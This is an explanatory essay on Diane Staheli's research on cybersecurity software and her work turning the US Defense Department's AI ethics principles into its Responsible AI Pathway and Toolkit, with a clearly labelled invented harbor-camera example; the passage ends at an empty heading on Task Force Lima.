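# Diane Staheli on implementing responsible AI in the US Department of Defense

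## The ethics principles and Staheli's research before the Pentagon

Diane Staheli specializes in software engineering and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center in Massachusetts that develops technology for US national security. In 2022 the US Department of Defense (DoD) appointed her Chief of Responsible AI. Responsible AI is the department's name for its approach to designing, testing, fielding and using AI in line with five ethics principles, which it adopted in February 2020. Staheli's task was to turn these principles, which take up less than a page, into engineering and management work that the department's programs could carry out.

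### The five principles

The AI Ethical Principles apply to everything the department does with AI, in combat and outside it. Reduced to a sentence each, from the wording in a fact sheet, the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), they are:

- Responsible: DoD personnel use appropriate judgment when they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias in its AI to a minimum.
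- Traceable: the relevant people understand an AI system, how its developers built it and how to operate it, with methods, data sources and documentation that someone can audit.
- Reliable: every system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers build systems that do their intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can shut down if they misbehave.

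The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the DoD formed in 2018 to help its branches adopt AI, led the development of this guidance. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*, a provision in the next year's defense authorization act helped prompt the department to write its own principles. The JAIC's first Responsible AI chief, Alka Patel, arrived in early 2020 and left in October 2021, after 20 months. Several weeks later, the DoD announced that it would place the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the chief data officer's organization under a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO began work in February 2022, as MeriTalk (2022) reported. The news of Staheli's appointment came nearly nine months after Patel left.

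The five principles are hard to object to, but they are also hard to build anything from because their wording is vague. Under the "traceable" principle, for example, "relevant personnel" should "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology". If the technology is a model that ranks security alerts on a military network, several people could be relevant, and each needs to understand something different. The analyst on the night shift needs to see within seconds why one alert outranks another. An investigator who arrives six months later needs the training data and the version history, which would not help the analyst. The officer who decides whether to buy the model needs to know when its rankings go wrong. It is also unclear what counts as "appropriate" understanding. Perhaps the analyst should be able to predict the model's mistakes, but someone would have to decide how many of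 them and who checks. Until somebody settles these questions, a program manager has nothing to write into a contract or a test plan.

The principles are arguably right to be vague, because the DoD uses AI from the back office to the battlefield, and a rule precise enough for a targeting aid would make no sense for software that sorts invoices. But someone then has to work out the specifics at a lower level. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks took a step toward this in May 2021, when she signed a memo with six tenets for implementation. Under the tenet on "warfighter trust", for instance, the department was to establish a framework for testing that included real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. This was closer to engineering, though someone still had to decide which measures to use and whose feedback to collect. In an interview with the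 office's press staff, CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), Staheli later said her team thought it important for the June 2022 plan for carrying out the principles to be "extremely specific" about the actions people had to take.

### Staheli's training and career

Staheli's first degree, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was in communication, studio art and film. She then earned a master's in human factors in information design from Bentley University and another in information technology and software engineering from Harvard. She spent ten years in industry, at employers ranging from a small home-networking startup to a global information security company. During that time, according to MeriTalk, she managed web projects and infrastructure at RSA. She joined Lincoln Laboratory in 2010 and stayed for more than 11 years.

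At the laboratory she led several research groups that worked on cybersecurity, intelligence, joint military operations and homeland security. When the JAIC, which she later joined, was starting up, she worked with its leaders on a study. She told the CDAO that the study helped define the JAIC's first missions, but she did not describe its method or findings, so its influence is difficult to judge.

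### What the studies found

Most of Staheli's published research is about how to build software that helps people defend computer networks and how to find out whether it does, a narrower subject than AI ethics. The papers date from 2014 to 2019 and the tools in them are now old, but their method is relevant here.

Members of VizSec, a research community founded in 2004, design visual displays of network-security data in the hope that analysts will spot in a picture what they would miss in a log. In 2014, Staheli, Yu and six others surveyed how these designers checked that their displays worked. For *Visualization Evaluation for Cyber Security*, they went through 130 papers from the community's proceedings and found some form of evaluation in 49. They sorted the evaluations by what the researchers had measured, by technique, and by whether any users had taken part.

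Nearly half of the evaluations involved no users, though the paper's figures are rough and its two counts differ. In one, 46% of evaluations involved no users, 32% used experts and 10% used non-experts, while no details were given for the rest. A table in the same paper counts 45 cases without users (49%), 21 with experts (23%), 17 with lay users (18%) and nine unreported (10%).

In 48% of evaluations, the only technique was a "usage scenario", in which researchers demonstrate how somebody might use their tool instead of testing it with users. Many designers called this a case study, but Staheli and colleagues reserved that term for work with real data and real users. Of 44 papers since 2006 that contained either kind of study, they found six that met the stricter standard. Researchers who did recruit experts mostly asked them whether the features were useful (73%) or the tool was easy to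 use (42%). Only 3% looked at mental workload. Nobody had followed users over a long period. According to the survey, this is because security rules keep researchers out of the rooms where analysts work, and managers see little return on lending their analysts out.

In the survey, Staheli and her co-authors defined the "visualization system" as the computer, the person using it and the surroundings that affect how the two interact. By that definition, a system can fail even when its code does what the programmer intended.

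Staheli tried to do better in her next papers, which she wrote with Sean McKenna and Miriah Meyer of the University of Utah. Their 2015 paper, *Unlocking User-Centered Design Methods for Building Cyber Security Visualizations*, describes how to learn the needs of users who have almost no time to spare. For a new security dashboard, the team held a dozen interviews over six weeks and condensed them into four personas, which are short portraits of typical users: an analyst, a network operations manager, a director of information technology and a chief executive. They chose to design for only the first two. They also tried different ways of drawing five minutes of traffic from the university's network, about 2.3 million records. With some images borrowed from other papers, this gave them twenty sketches, which they spent three hours showing to one of the university's analysts. He liked maps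 but found treemaps, which pack data into nested rectangles, confusing, so the team replaced the treemap in their first prototype with a map. The three acknowledged that one analyst is thin evidence for a design decision, though many of the projects in the survey had consulted none.

*BubbleNet* (McKenna, Staheli and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the resulting dashboard. Five analysts and four managers each spent an hour using it with real data from an organization's network. They carried out set tasks while thinking aloud, answered open questions and filled in a standard ten-item usability questionnaire. The dashboard averaged 74.7 out of 100, compared with 68 for an average system, and individual scores ranged from 42.5 to 90. Two of the paper's authors ran the sessions, and the team fixed some faults between sessions. The test did not compare the dashboard with a rival tool, so the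 average score shows little more than that most of these nine people found it easy enough to use.

BubbleNet's above-average usability score gave the team almost no indication of whether the tool suited the job. Participants had given a lower mark to the statement that they would like to use the system frequently, and the reason became clearer when the team later showed the dashboard to analysts at three working cyber operations centers. These analysts needed to combine many sources of data, and BubbleNet handled only one. The developers had to rebuild it around a different design.

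The rebuilt version appears to be the "Cyber Dashboard" in *Cloudbreak* (Staheli, Mancuso and colleagues, 2016), which describes a larger program. Cloudbreak was Lincoln Laboratory's attempt to get software to the regional military commands faster than the normal purchasing process, which took at least two to three years. From 2012, its researchers regularly visited the Pacific and Southern Commands and the Defense Information Systems Agency, typically for a week or longer, and interviewed analysts. One of their tools sorted the millions of alerts that the commands' monitoring software produced each day. The team ran formal evaluations of it but got the most useful feedback from watching people use it. In one session, an operator highlighted dozens of table rows with the mouse and pasted them into a spreadsheet for an incident report. No one had listed this as a requirement, but the developers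 wrote an export function, tested it and delivered it to several commands within three days. The dashboard went through 92 versions in 2015.

Staheli and colleagues concluded that operators ignored features that took too many steps, and that a tool without an immediate, visible benefit became "just another tool" and went unused. Most operators moved to a new post every two or three years, so developers could not count on finding the same expertise from one visit to the next. Maintenance also needed funding after the researchers left. Staheli and colleagues were assessing a program they had built themselves. They write that the alert tool made operators more efficient and more accurate, but they report no figures for either.

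For another 2016 paper, *Collaborative Data Analysis and Discovery for Cyber Security*, Staheli, Mancuso and colleagues interviewed 37 people at eight work centers of one global organization over three months to design a shared notebook for investigations. Analysts collaborated more than anyone above them in the hierarchy, but they had a reason to keep unfinished work to themselves, because an expert's reputation rested on personally finding what was hard to find. Better sharing features would not have changed that incentive. The team proposed a leaderboard that would give analysts credit for contributing to other people's cases.

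### How far this carries over to AI

Of Staheli's papers, *Considerations for Human-Machine Teaming in Cybersecurity* (Gomez, Mancuso and Staheli, 2019) is the closest to her later job. It examines what it would take for analysts to work alongside software that acts partly on its own. It is a position paper based on observations of security work, not an experiment. Its main argument is that this software is hard to supervise. Earlier research on human-machine teams had mostly studied unmanned vehicles, which a human supervisor can watch and correct. A security analyst often can't supervise software this way. To check whether it has correctly declared a network clean, she would have to know whether an intruder is there, which is what she was using the software to find out. Spot checks have the same problem, and reading the source code is seldom practical.

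So the analyst needs each result to come with reasons to trust it. Gomez and colleagues suggested that tools record how they reached a finding and show how uncertain it is. They also wanted machine learning to be explainable to the analysts who depend on it, since recent work had concentrated on explaining models to the people who build them. This is very nearly a specific version of the "traceable" principle, in which the relevant person is the analyst and an appropriate understanding is one that lets her decide whether to act on the finding.

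Staheli may have brought this way of working to the Pentagon. She called the move "a natural evolution of my prior work" in her CDAO interview, but she cited none of these papers, so a closer link is an inference. Other parts of the interview give it some support. She said her team's first step was to find out which tools the department needed and who needed them, and she listed developers, Responsible AI practitioners, program managers and senior leaders as separate audiences. Someone who had spent years sorting users into analysts, managers and directors would naturally begin there. She also probably arrived with a low opinion of tools that nobody had tried out on their users.

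The methods have limits that her new job would expose. Watching an operator for an afternoon can reveal a clumsy export function, but it is unlikely to reveal that a model performs worse on one group of people than another, or that it fails in conditions nobody has yet encountered. The principles on bias and reliability address these failures. Cloudbreak also depended on researchers who could spend a week at a time with a handful of commands, and an office responsible for the whole DoD cannot do that for every program.

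Staheli worked on those harder problems before 2022, but little of that work is public. The last group she led at the laboratory concentrated on robustness, resilience, explainability and ethics. *Ms. Diane Staheli* (2022), a speaker's biography from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, describes the group's field as advanced AI research and AI assurance, which means giving people evidence-based grounds for confidence in a system. DefenseScoop reported that she also belonged to a working group on AI assurance under the Director of National Intelligence. Yet up to 2022 her entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Diane Staheli*, consists mainly of papers on security displays and benchmark problems for data analysis, plus three workshop volumes on AI for cybersecurity. None of the titles is about the ethics or assurance of AI. Defense laboratories do plenty of work that never reaches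 a journal, so the gap may reflect publication practices more than what her group did.

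## Chief of Responsible AI, 2022 to 2023: from principles to assigned tasks

The CDAO's *NEWS / MEDIA* page dates the announcement of Staheli's appointment to June 1, 2022. That same day, the office reached full operating capability, the military's term for being ready to do its whole job, as Nextgov reported in *With New Hires, Pentagon's AI Office Reaches Full Operating Capability* (2022). Three weeks later, the DoD released the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 47-page plan for putting the five principles into practice. Staheli's main job was to carry out this plan.

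### The plan she inherited

Other people had written most of the Pathway before Staheli arrived. On May 17 Jane Pinelis, then chief of AI assurance at the JAIC, told an Atlantic Council audience that the plan was waiting for the deputy secretary's signature, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Closing in on 'Ethical' AI Implementation* (2022). The title page of the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) credits the Responsible AI Working Council, where the department's components coordinate their work on responsible AI. The council had about a year to prepare the plan, which responded to the memo Kathleen Hicks signed in May 2021.

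Staheli joined when the plan was nearly finished. In the introduction to its December 2022 interview with her, the CDAO wrote that she took the job "just weeks" before the office reached full operating capability and that she "spearheaded this important document to publication". The published file is labeled as revised on June 3 and signed on June 15, although DefenseScoop reported that Hicks signed it on June 21. On any of these dates, Staheli had only weeks to work on it. Getting a plan that assigns work to many offices through its last approvals may well have been difficult, but the CDAO did not describe what she did.

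Later accounts differ in how much credit they give her for the Pathway. Constellation Research's biography lists "launching" it among her accomplishments, which fits the dates. ExecutiveBiz's *CDAO's Diane Staheli Says Responsible AI is 'Important Step Forward' for DOD*, a promotion for a conference, credits her with "a key role in creating" it, which is hard to believe given the dates, unless she contributed from outside the department.

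### How the Pathway works

The Pathway is organized around the six tenets in Hicks's memo. For each tenet, it sets a goal and lists numbered tasks, called lines of effort. There are more than 60 tasks, each with a responsible office and an estimated timeline. The goals in the table below follow the short wording in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, slides by Drew Brooks, who later led the department's work on Responsible AI tools. The examples come from press coverage of the Pathway and from Staheli's interview.

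| Tenet | Goal | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Modernize structures for continuous oversight | Give users and developers a way to report concerns |
| Warfighter trust | Reach justified confidence through training and testing | Train staff and monitor systems in real time |
| Product and acquisition life cycle | Find and reduce risks at every stage | Develop resources and tools for people who buy AI |
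| Requirements validation | Match AI systems to operational needs | Change how the military sets requirements, through a memorandum from its Joint Requirements Oversight Council |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Build shared understanding at home and abroad | Start an academic consortium |
| AI workforce | Build, train, equip and retain a skilled workforce | Track who in the department has AI expertise |

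The plan is organized by tenet, so the work that serves any one of the five principles is spread across it. For example, one principle is that AI must be traceable, so that someone can audit it. An auditor first has to know that a system exists, and in 2022 the DoD was still compiling an inventory of its AI, a task listed under the governance tenet as line of effort 1.2.4. Staheli said in the interview that the work was under way within the CDAO, which was collecting data with GameChanger, a search tool on the department's Advana data platform.

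An inventory covers only a small part of the principle, since a list entry shows little about how developers built a system. To learn that, an auditor needs documents such as data cards and model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a dataset or a model and its limits. Brooks lists both among the tools for traceability. The night-shift analyst instead needs an explanation on her screen, which has to come from a different task.

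Outside experts mostly welcomed the naming of responsible offices. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting 'responsible AI'*, Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security said it was now clearer which offices had "the most skin in the game". *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also praised the plan's clear direction but said the list of tasks showed how much work was left.

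Much of that work belonged to offices that Staheli did not run. She said the CDAO's role was to "synchronize and coordinate". Her own part was to steer the effort and give day-to-day expert help to the people involved, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing 'responsible AI'*. Someone in that position can notice that an office is late and offer to help, but it usually takes a more senior official to make the office finish.

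The plan also faced practical obstacles. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many of its ambitions were in tension with the department's infrastructure and security rules. One task, for example, was to create a central repository of exemplary uses of AI, which she said requires cloud computing and does not work if each organization keeps its data to itself. David Spirk, a former chief data officer of the department, expected a shortage of people with both the technical skill and the military knowledge to measure problems and fix them.

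The Pathway left open whether the DoD needed a new review procedure to check that its warfare capabilities were consistent with the ethics principles, and told officials to explore the question. Gregory Allen, who had been the JAIC's director of strategy and policy, wanted the department to update its existing reviews instead. Weapons already go through legal reviews and have to meet safety standards, whether or not they contain AI. Programs are used to these reviews, whereas a separate ethics review could easily become one more form to fill in. But Allen's approach would put questions about machine learning in front of lawyers and safety engineers who may know little about it, and Spirk's shortage of experts would make that worse.

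### Testing and justified confidence

Allen thought the tasks under "warfighter trust" were especially big. The DoD generally had no mature procedures for showing that a new AI system met the standards for safety-critical or mission-critical work. He warned that unless it invested in testing early, promising systems would get stuck in development because nobody had the capacity to test them. Chris Meserole, an AI researcher at Brookings, told the news outlet C4ISRNET that methods for testing machine-learning systems were sometimes unclear, so scientists did not always know how the systems fail.

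The CDAO's information sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (July 25, 2022) recommends treating responsible AI "just like performance, reliability, and safety requirements", from the first design onward. It also warns that there will be no "magic 'RAI' numbers" to set requirements against. The sheet lists Staheli as the contact but names no author, so it is evidence of her office's thinking and not necessarily of her own.

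These two statements are hard to combine. A performance requirement usually comes with a number that a tester can check, such as a radio's minimum range. For responsible AI, the sheet asks programs to build an assurance case, which is a structured argument for a claim about a system, with evidence for each step. Suppose the claim is that a model for ranking security alerts will not put a serious attack on a particular network far down the list. Its developers might first run the model on recordings of past attacks. A high score would support only this first step, because it would not show whether analysts would notice the alerts in time. The developers might therefore also watch analysts use the model during an exercise. Attackers change their methods, so the argument would need a third part, perhaps a plan to check the rankings every month.

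Somebody still has to decide when a case is good enough, and the sheet does not name that person. Two reviewers could disagree about the same evidence, which is much less likely when they are measuring a radio's range. But a single score for responsibility would be worse than none if a commander took it to mean that nobody needed to look further.

According to the sheet, testing must continue after the military starts using a system, because testers cannot try every operating condition and both the software and its surroundings keep changing. Testers also have to use a realistic context, with the people and other systems that the AI will work with. Staheli's survey of security displays had similarly counted the user and the surroundings as part of the system.

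Too few people knew enough about both ethics and testing to do this for every program. The CDAO planned to write frameworks and guidance so that ordinary program staff could draft a defensible evaluation plan for the experts to review and adjust. This would let the experts help many more programs than Cloudbreak's week-long visits had, though a reviewer who sees only a plan can miss things that a visitor would notice.

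Pinelis, by then the CDAO's chief of AI assurance, described the purpose of this work as "justified confidence" in a quotation on the sheet. She added that different stakeholders need different levels of assurance, with different arguments and evidence. For example, an operator might need to know under what conditions a system becomes unreliable, while an official who approves it for use might want the complete test results.

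The Pathway calls its desired end state "trust" and uses the word dozens of times without clearly defining it. Pinelis told FedScoop that her field tries to avoid the word because it has "something like 300 definitions", most of them qualitative. For soldiers and their equipment, she measured trust by reliance, or "literally will the person use it". Reliance is easy to observe, but people can rely on a system that does not deserve it, for example because the department advertised it well. Confidence is justified only if it follows the evidence, so a bad test result should make operators rely on the system less.

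### Staheli's plans for the first year

Staheli's fullest public statement from her time as chief is the December 2022 interview with the CDAO's own press staff. They did not ask about delays or disagreements, but she was fairly concrete about what her team was doing.

She wanted the Pathway to be specific so that the department could "achieve meaningful results". If a task is as vague as a principle, the office responsible for it cannot tell when it has finished.

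She focused mostly on tools. The team was about to start an analysis that would separate tools specific to responsible AI, such as software for reducing bias or explaining a model's output, from tools and practices that any good machine-learning team should have, such as continuous integration, in which developers merge and test small changes often. The team would then choose candidate tools for pilot programs, encourage developers to submit more, and run experiments to see which were useful.

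Brooks's later slides suggest how the tools differed by audience. Developers and testers would get software that looks for bias in their data, while senior leaders would get a dashboard of risk and compliance across programs. A program manager can't use the raw output of a bias test unless someone explains what to do about it.

The next project was a curriculum that would set a baseline for what the department's AI courses taught people in each role, and offer more depth to anyone considering a career in the field. A Department of Defense fact sheet from September 2022 describes pilot courses her team could build on, which the JAIC had designed for groups such as generals, data scientists and acquisition staff. Outside the department, she was starting an academic consortium to encourage basic research and introduce students to defense problems. She hoped it would eventually produce a strong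 base of practitioners across the country.

Staheli's team was working with Tradewind, the department's channel for buying AI. The Working Council, which had prepared the Pathway, now had a formal role in carrying it out. Staheli expected the council to find out what was going well and what was causing trouble. She wanted the tool suite to reach a "minimally viable product" within a year, a first version that people could use and criticize.

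An office can finish a list of tasks like this without improving a single AI system. It can write a curriculum and mark that line of effort as complete without ever learning whether the course helped a program manager make better decisions. Making the tasks more specific does not solve this and may make it worse, since a precisely worded task is easier to tick off. One line of effort required the department to define key performance metrics, and Staheli said that besides tracking completion, "we also want to know if our work is having an impact". She expected to have enough data and lessons to analyze after a year, and promised to report progress to the community in 2023.

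This is the right answer to the objection, but it was only a plan, and she did not name any measure of impact. Impact is hard to measure because the best result of responsible AI is an accident that does not happen, and nobody can count those directly. Comparing programs that used her team's tools with programs that did not could mislead, because well-run programs are probably more likely to volunteer. More modest measures might work, such as how often an assessment led a team to change its design, or how many serious faults testers found before a system went into use. Staheli had good reason to be careful about convenient numbers after BubbleNet's usability score.

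### The NATO board and public appearances

Staheli was also the first US representative on NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, according to the Constellation Research biography. NATO approved six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. They overlap heavily with the DoD's but include lawfulness and explainability, which the American list does not name separately. NATO says the board's job is to help put these principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society.

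The board gives advice and writes standards. Its first task was to produce toolkits for NATO's own organizations, including a certification standard for responsible AI. This was to be a process standard, which sets out the steps a team must take when it builds and checks a system, but not how well the system must perform. People in charge of NATO's AI projects would periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. NATO's organizations would have to follow the standard once the board issued it, but member countries could choose whether to use the material. According to NATO (2023), the board met on February 7, 2023, to begin work on the standard and planned to finish it by the end of that year. Neither account describes what Staheli contributed.

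She spoke at several events in this period, but they added little to the public record of her views. DARPA listed her for a session on October 26, 2022, about the ethical, legal and societal implications of decision-making for autonomous systems. In 2023 ExecutiveBiz advertised her as a panelist at a forum on trusted AI and quoted the December interview. MeriTalk reported that when she took the job, she wrote on LinkedIn that she was "honored to be taking on this role".

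It is not clear exactly when she left the post. The United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation's biography of her, last updated in March 2023, lists her as chief, as does the ExecutiveBiz advertisement, which appeared shortly after June 2023. But the U.S. Air Force's *JULY 2023* (2023), a speaker list for an event on large language models, describes her as a Responsible AI expert from MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

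## The Responsible AI Toolkit and generative AI, 2023 to 2024

In December 2022, Staheli wanted a first version of her team's tool suite within a year. The CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit eleven months later, on November 14, 2023, though Staheli had probably left by then. The toolkit is a website that takes AI teams through questions about their projects and points them to software that can help with the answers.

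### Who made the Toolkit

Constellation Research's biography of Staheli, written during her later job at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), credits her with "launching" the Toolkit. If launching means releasing, this is doubtful, because the U.S. Air Force speaker list from July suggests that she had already left. It lists her under Lincoln Laboratory and omits her title as chief. The affiliation alone is not conclusive, since researchers at such laboratories sometimes serve in government on loan and keep their old employer. She had apparently not joined the White House by October 2, because OSTP's staff list for that date does not include her (OSTP 2023). Matthew Johnson gave a talk as acting chief on February 20, 2024. Staheli most likely left around the middle of 2023, though given these dates she could have left several months later.

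*DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), the slides for that talk, also lists Johnson as chief architect of the Toolkit. The slides contain the best evidence that work on the Toolkit began under Staheli. Its database of tools drew partly on a survey from fiscal year 2022, which ended in September 2022, four months after she became chief. The version released in 2023 was also described as a "minimum viable product", nearly the phrase she had used.

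The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023) also credits the Responsible AI division, the Working Council and experts from universities, industry and government for their contributions. Brooks, whose slides summarize the Pathway, became the Toolkit's product owner, according to *Andrew Brooks*, a biography from the defense information center CSIAC. Staheli seems to have started the project and Johnson seems to have led the design, but these sources don't show which parts of the finished product were Staheli's idea.

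### How the Toolkit works

According to the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, the toolkit's designers built on worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. They also used the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns in system design.

The central assessment, SHIELD, has six activities that roughly follow a project from its first idea to its retirement. The table summarizes them, drawing on the Toolkit's main guide, *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, and on the more detailed questions in *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, both from the CDAO.

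| Activity | What the team does | What it should have afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Set Foundations | Finds the relevant laws and policies, consults the people affected, describes the use | Limits on intended use and a senior official accountable for the risks |
| Hone Operationalizations | Turns needs into specifications, assesses risks, examines the data | Metrics, benchmarks for failure and a list of concerns |
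| Improve and Innovate | Reduces the risks, sets contract terms, budgets for upkeep | Fixes, updated data and model cards, a schedule for retraining |
| Evaluate Progress | Tests the components and the whole system, trains users | Test results, including some from operational conditions |
| Log for Traceability | Sets up incident reports and audits, checks the documents | A record that others can audit and learn from |
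| Detect via Continuous Monitoring | Watches for declining performance, misuse and changed conditions | Procedures to update, roll back or shut down the system |

Short notes called Statements of Concern connect these activities. Each takes a sentence or two to describe a risk, or sometimes an opportunity, and the team attaches a priority, a way to measure the problem and possible remedies. One of the CDAO's *Examples of Statements of Concern* is that a system might disclose sensitive data about individuals. The suggested measurement is software that monitors how easily someone could re-identify them, and the remedies include encrypting data and limiting who has access. The team returns to its list at every later stage. (The main guide puts the writing of this list in the first activity and the detailed questions put it in the second, which probably makes little difference in practice.)

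The detailed questions fall under 28 headings, many with a dozen questions or more. To keep the list manageable, the designers tagged each item with the roles it concerns, from mission commander to data steward. They used a common management scheme that distinguishes the person who does a task from the person accountable for it, and both from those who support the work, give advice or just need to know. A data scientist can filter the list to the items that concern her, and the program manager does not need to know every answer.

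Another filter sorts the questions by ethics principle. The designers built it by going through the principles phrase by phrase and asking what kind of tool each phrase would require, which also showed them where no suitable tool existed. For example, the "governable" principle requires that systems can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". For a model that detects and tracks objects, the CDAO matches part of this phrase to tools that estimate the model's uncertainty or recognize inputs unlike anything in its training data. These tools give engineers something more concrete to install, but they don't cover the rest of the principle, such as the ability to shut the system down, which the team has to address under other questions.

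The CDAO's *RAI Tools List* contains about 70 tools, mostly open-source software that was already standard in industry. The office presented them as examples, without endorsing any, and planned to replace many with tools of its own. DoD staff still had to get each tool through the normal software approval process before installing it.

### Scoring risk with DAGR

SHIELD relies on the CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* for finding and rating risks. Teams using the guide look for social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks. It recommends dealing with risks in the data first, because bad data undermines everything built on it, and then with those in infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the operation of the model.

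The team then rates the probability of each risk on a four-step scale from very unlikely (up to about 20%) to very likely (above 80%), and its consequence from minor to extreme. A matrix converts the two ratings into a score. In the guide's example, a risk with extreme consequences scores 12 when it is likely and 4 once the team has made it very unlikely, which is consistent with multiplying two ratings from 1 to 4. The team adds up the remaining scores in each category and compares the totals with limits set by the decision-makers. If the totals are too high, the team should refer the decision on whether to field the system to a higher level.

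An AI system that depends on another inherits part of the other's risk. If the other system has a social risk total of 7 and the team puts the strength of the dependency at 30%, the dependent system's social total rises by 2.1. The team has to estimate that percentage itself.

These numbers can help people start discussing which risks matter most, but they are too crude to settle the question. A one-in-five chance of an extreme outcome scores 4, the same as a one-in-a-million chance, because both count as very unlikely. Splitting one risk into two entries can raise a category's total without making the system any more dangerous. Under the guide's sample limits, every risk must score below 6, each category must total less than 30, and there must be zero risk of harm to people or the environment, a condition few weapons could meet. However, the CDAO warns that DAGR's questions are not criteria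 for approving or stopping a project.

### An invented example

Suppose a naval base wants a model that finds ships in its harbor camera pictures, so the officer on watch can decide where to send a patrol boat. The project and its numbers are invented, but each step follows questions in the Toolkit.

In Set Foundations, the team limits the model to finding ships with four fixed cameras. The model may not be used to judge whether a ship is hostile, and an officer must look at the picture before sending a boat. The base commander agrees to be accountable for the risks.

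In Hone Operationalizations, the team decides that the model must find at least 95% of ships longer than 20 meters. The CDAO asks at this stage whether the data represent the conditions of use. They do not, because nearly all the training pictures show clear summer days. The team writes a Statement of Concern that the model may miss ships in fog. It rates this risk as likely and its consequences as major, which gives a DAGR score of 9, and adds a separate requirement that the model find 90% of ships in fog.

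During Improve and Innovate, the team buys more images taken in haze and adds a tool that flags images unlike the training data. The CDAO tells teams to settle audit access and retraining with suppliers in advance, so the team's contract gives it access to the model for audits and requires the vendor to retrain the model.

In the next step, Evaluate Progress, the CDAO wants systems tested against natural disturbances as well as deliberate attacks. The test pictures contain 1,000 ships, 100 of them in fog. The model finds 891 of the 900 ships in clear weather but only 62 of those in fog. Its overall result of 95.3% passes the first requirement, but it badly fails the second. The team goes back a step and has the vendor retrain the model on several thousand pictures of real fog. The retrained model then finds 84 of the 100 ships in fog, which is still not enough.

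The base commander decides to use the model anyway, with the restriction that the software hands the watch back to a person whenever a visibility sensor in the harbor detects fog. The team judges that missing a ship because of the model's weakness in fog is now very unlikely, so it lowers the score to 3. It records both test results, the restriction, the commander's reasons and the date under Log for Traceability. It also adds the failure to the department's shared repository, so that the next team with a harbor camera knows to test in fog.

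For Detect via Continuous Monitoring, an officer checks 200 randomly chosen pictures by hand every week. The sample has to include pictures in which the model found nothing, because a missed ship produces no alert. If the model has missed more than 5% of the ships in the sample, the base returns to a fully human watch while the team investigates. Possible causes include a dirty lens or a new type of vessel. The CDAO asks teams to plan for such changes and for turning a system off.

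### Whether a voluntary process is enough

According to MeriTalk, Margie Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy chief, summarized the Toolkit at its release as three questions: whether the AI does what it should, whether it avoids doing what it shouldn't, and whether its users have the right training. Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023) described the Toolkit as the department's latest effort to demonstrate its commitment to ethical AI.

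By February 2024 Johnson's team had produced a version of the Toolkit for NATO and was developing collaborations with US intelligence agencies and South Korea. In autumn 2024 Breaking Defense reported that versions for the intelligence community, civilian agencies and foreign allies were finished or under way. This suggests that other governments and agencies found the structure worth copying, but showing that it made any AI system safer would require knowing how many projects used the Toolkit and what they changed as a result.

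The main objection is that a voluntary self-assessment can't stop a bad project. The CDAO concedes that the Toolkit has no legal or policy authority. Some questions are labeled "gates", which a team should resolve before moving to the next stage, but each project may adapt the gates and set its own thresholds. In the harbor example, the fog failure mattered only because the team had written down a requirement about fog. A less careful or more hurried team could have reported 95.3% and moved on. The Toolkit's questions would have prompted that team to think about the weather, but the team itself would have decided whether it had done so adequately.

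The designers tried to address the reasons teams avoid such assessments. Johnson and Hanna list the problems: existing processes could overwhelm a small team, they assumed expert knowledge of responsible AI, and projects across the DoD had little in common. A compulsory questionnaire long enough to cover every project would include many questions irrelevant to any one of them, and people would learn to fill it in without thinking. So the designers let teams use parts of the Toolkit separately. A team can use just the tools list, or a "LITE" version with only the gates. By 2025, according to Johnson's slides in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, there was also a "Rapid Deployment" version with the most essential questions.

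This argument works well for the typical team, which probably means well but lacks time and expertise. It doesn't help with a team that would rather not know about its system's problems. The CDAO's main guide also promises that if a project comes under scrutiny, its documents will quickly demonstrate "due diligence", leaving its owners free to focus on the mission. That gives teams a real incentive to document their work, but it rewards good documentation even when the system is poor.

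The designers' most convincing argument is that the Toolkit can supply evidence to reviews that do have authority. DoD Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, requires projects to show that they have plans to follow the ethics principles, and officials could use the Toolkit's documents for that. Johnson pointed out in DefenseScoop's *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon's autonomous weapon reviews* (2024) that the 3000.09 process is "not optional". His team was preparing materials to support it and planned mock reviews to work out what the documents should contain.

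But Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyzes intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. The invented harbor model would also fall outside the directive, since it only advises an officer. Such a system can still contribute to a lethal mistake if people trust it too much. For these projects, how much influence the Toolkit has depends on whether a commander, a lawyer or the official who authorizes new software asks to see the results. In February 2024 Johnson's team was still developing the dashboard that would let senior leaders monitor progress and risk across programs.

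### Task Force Lima and the generative AI version

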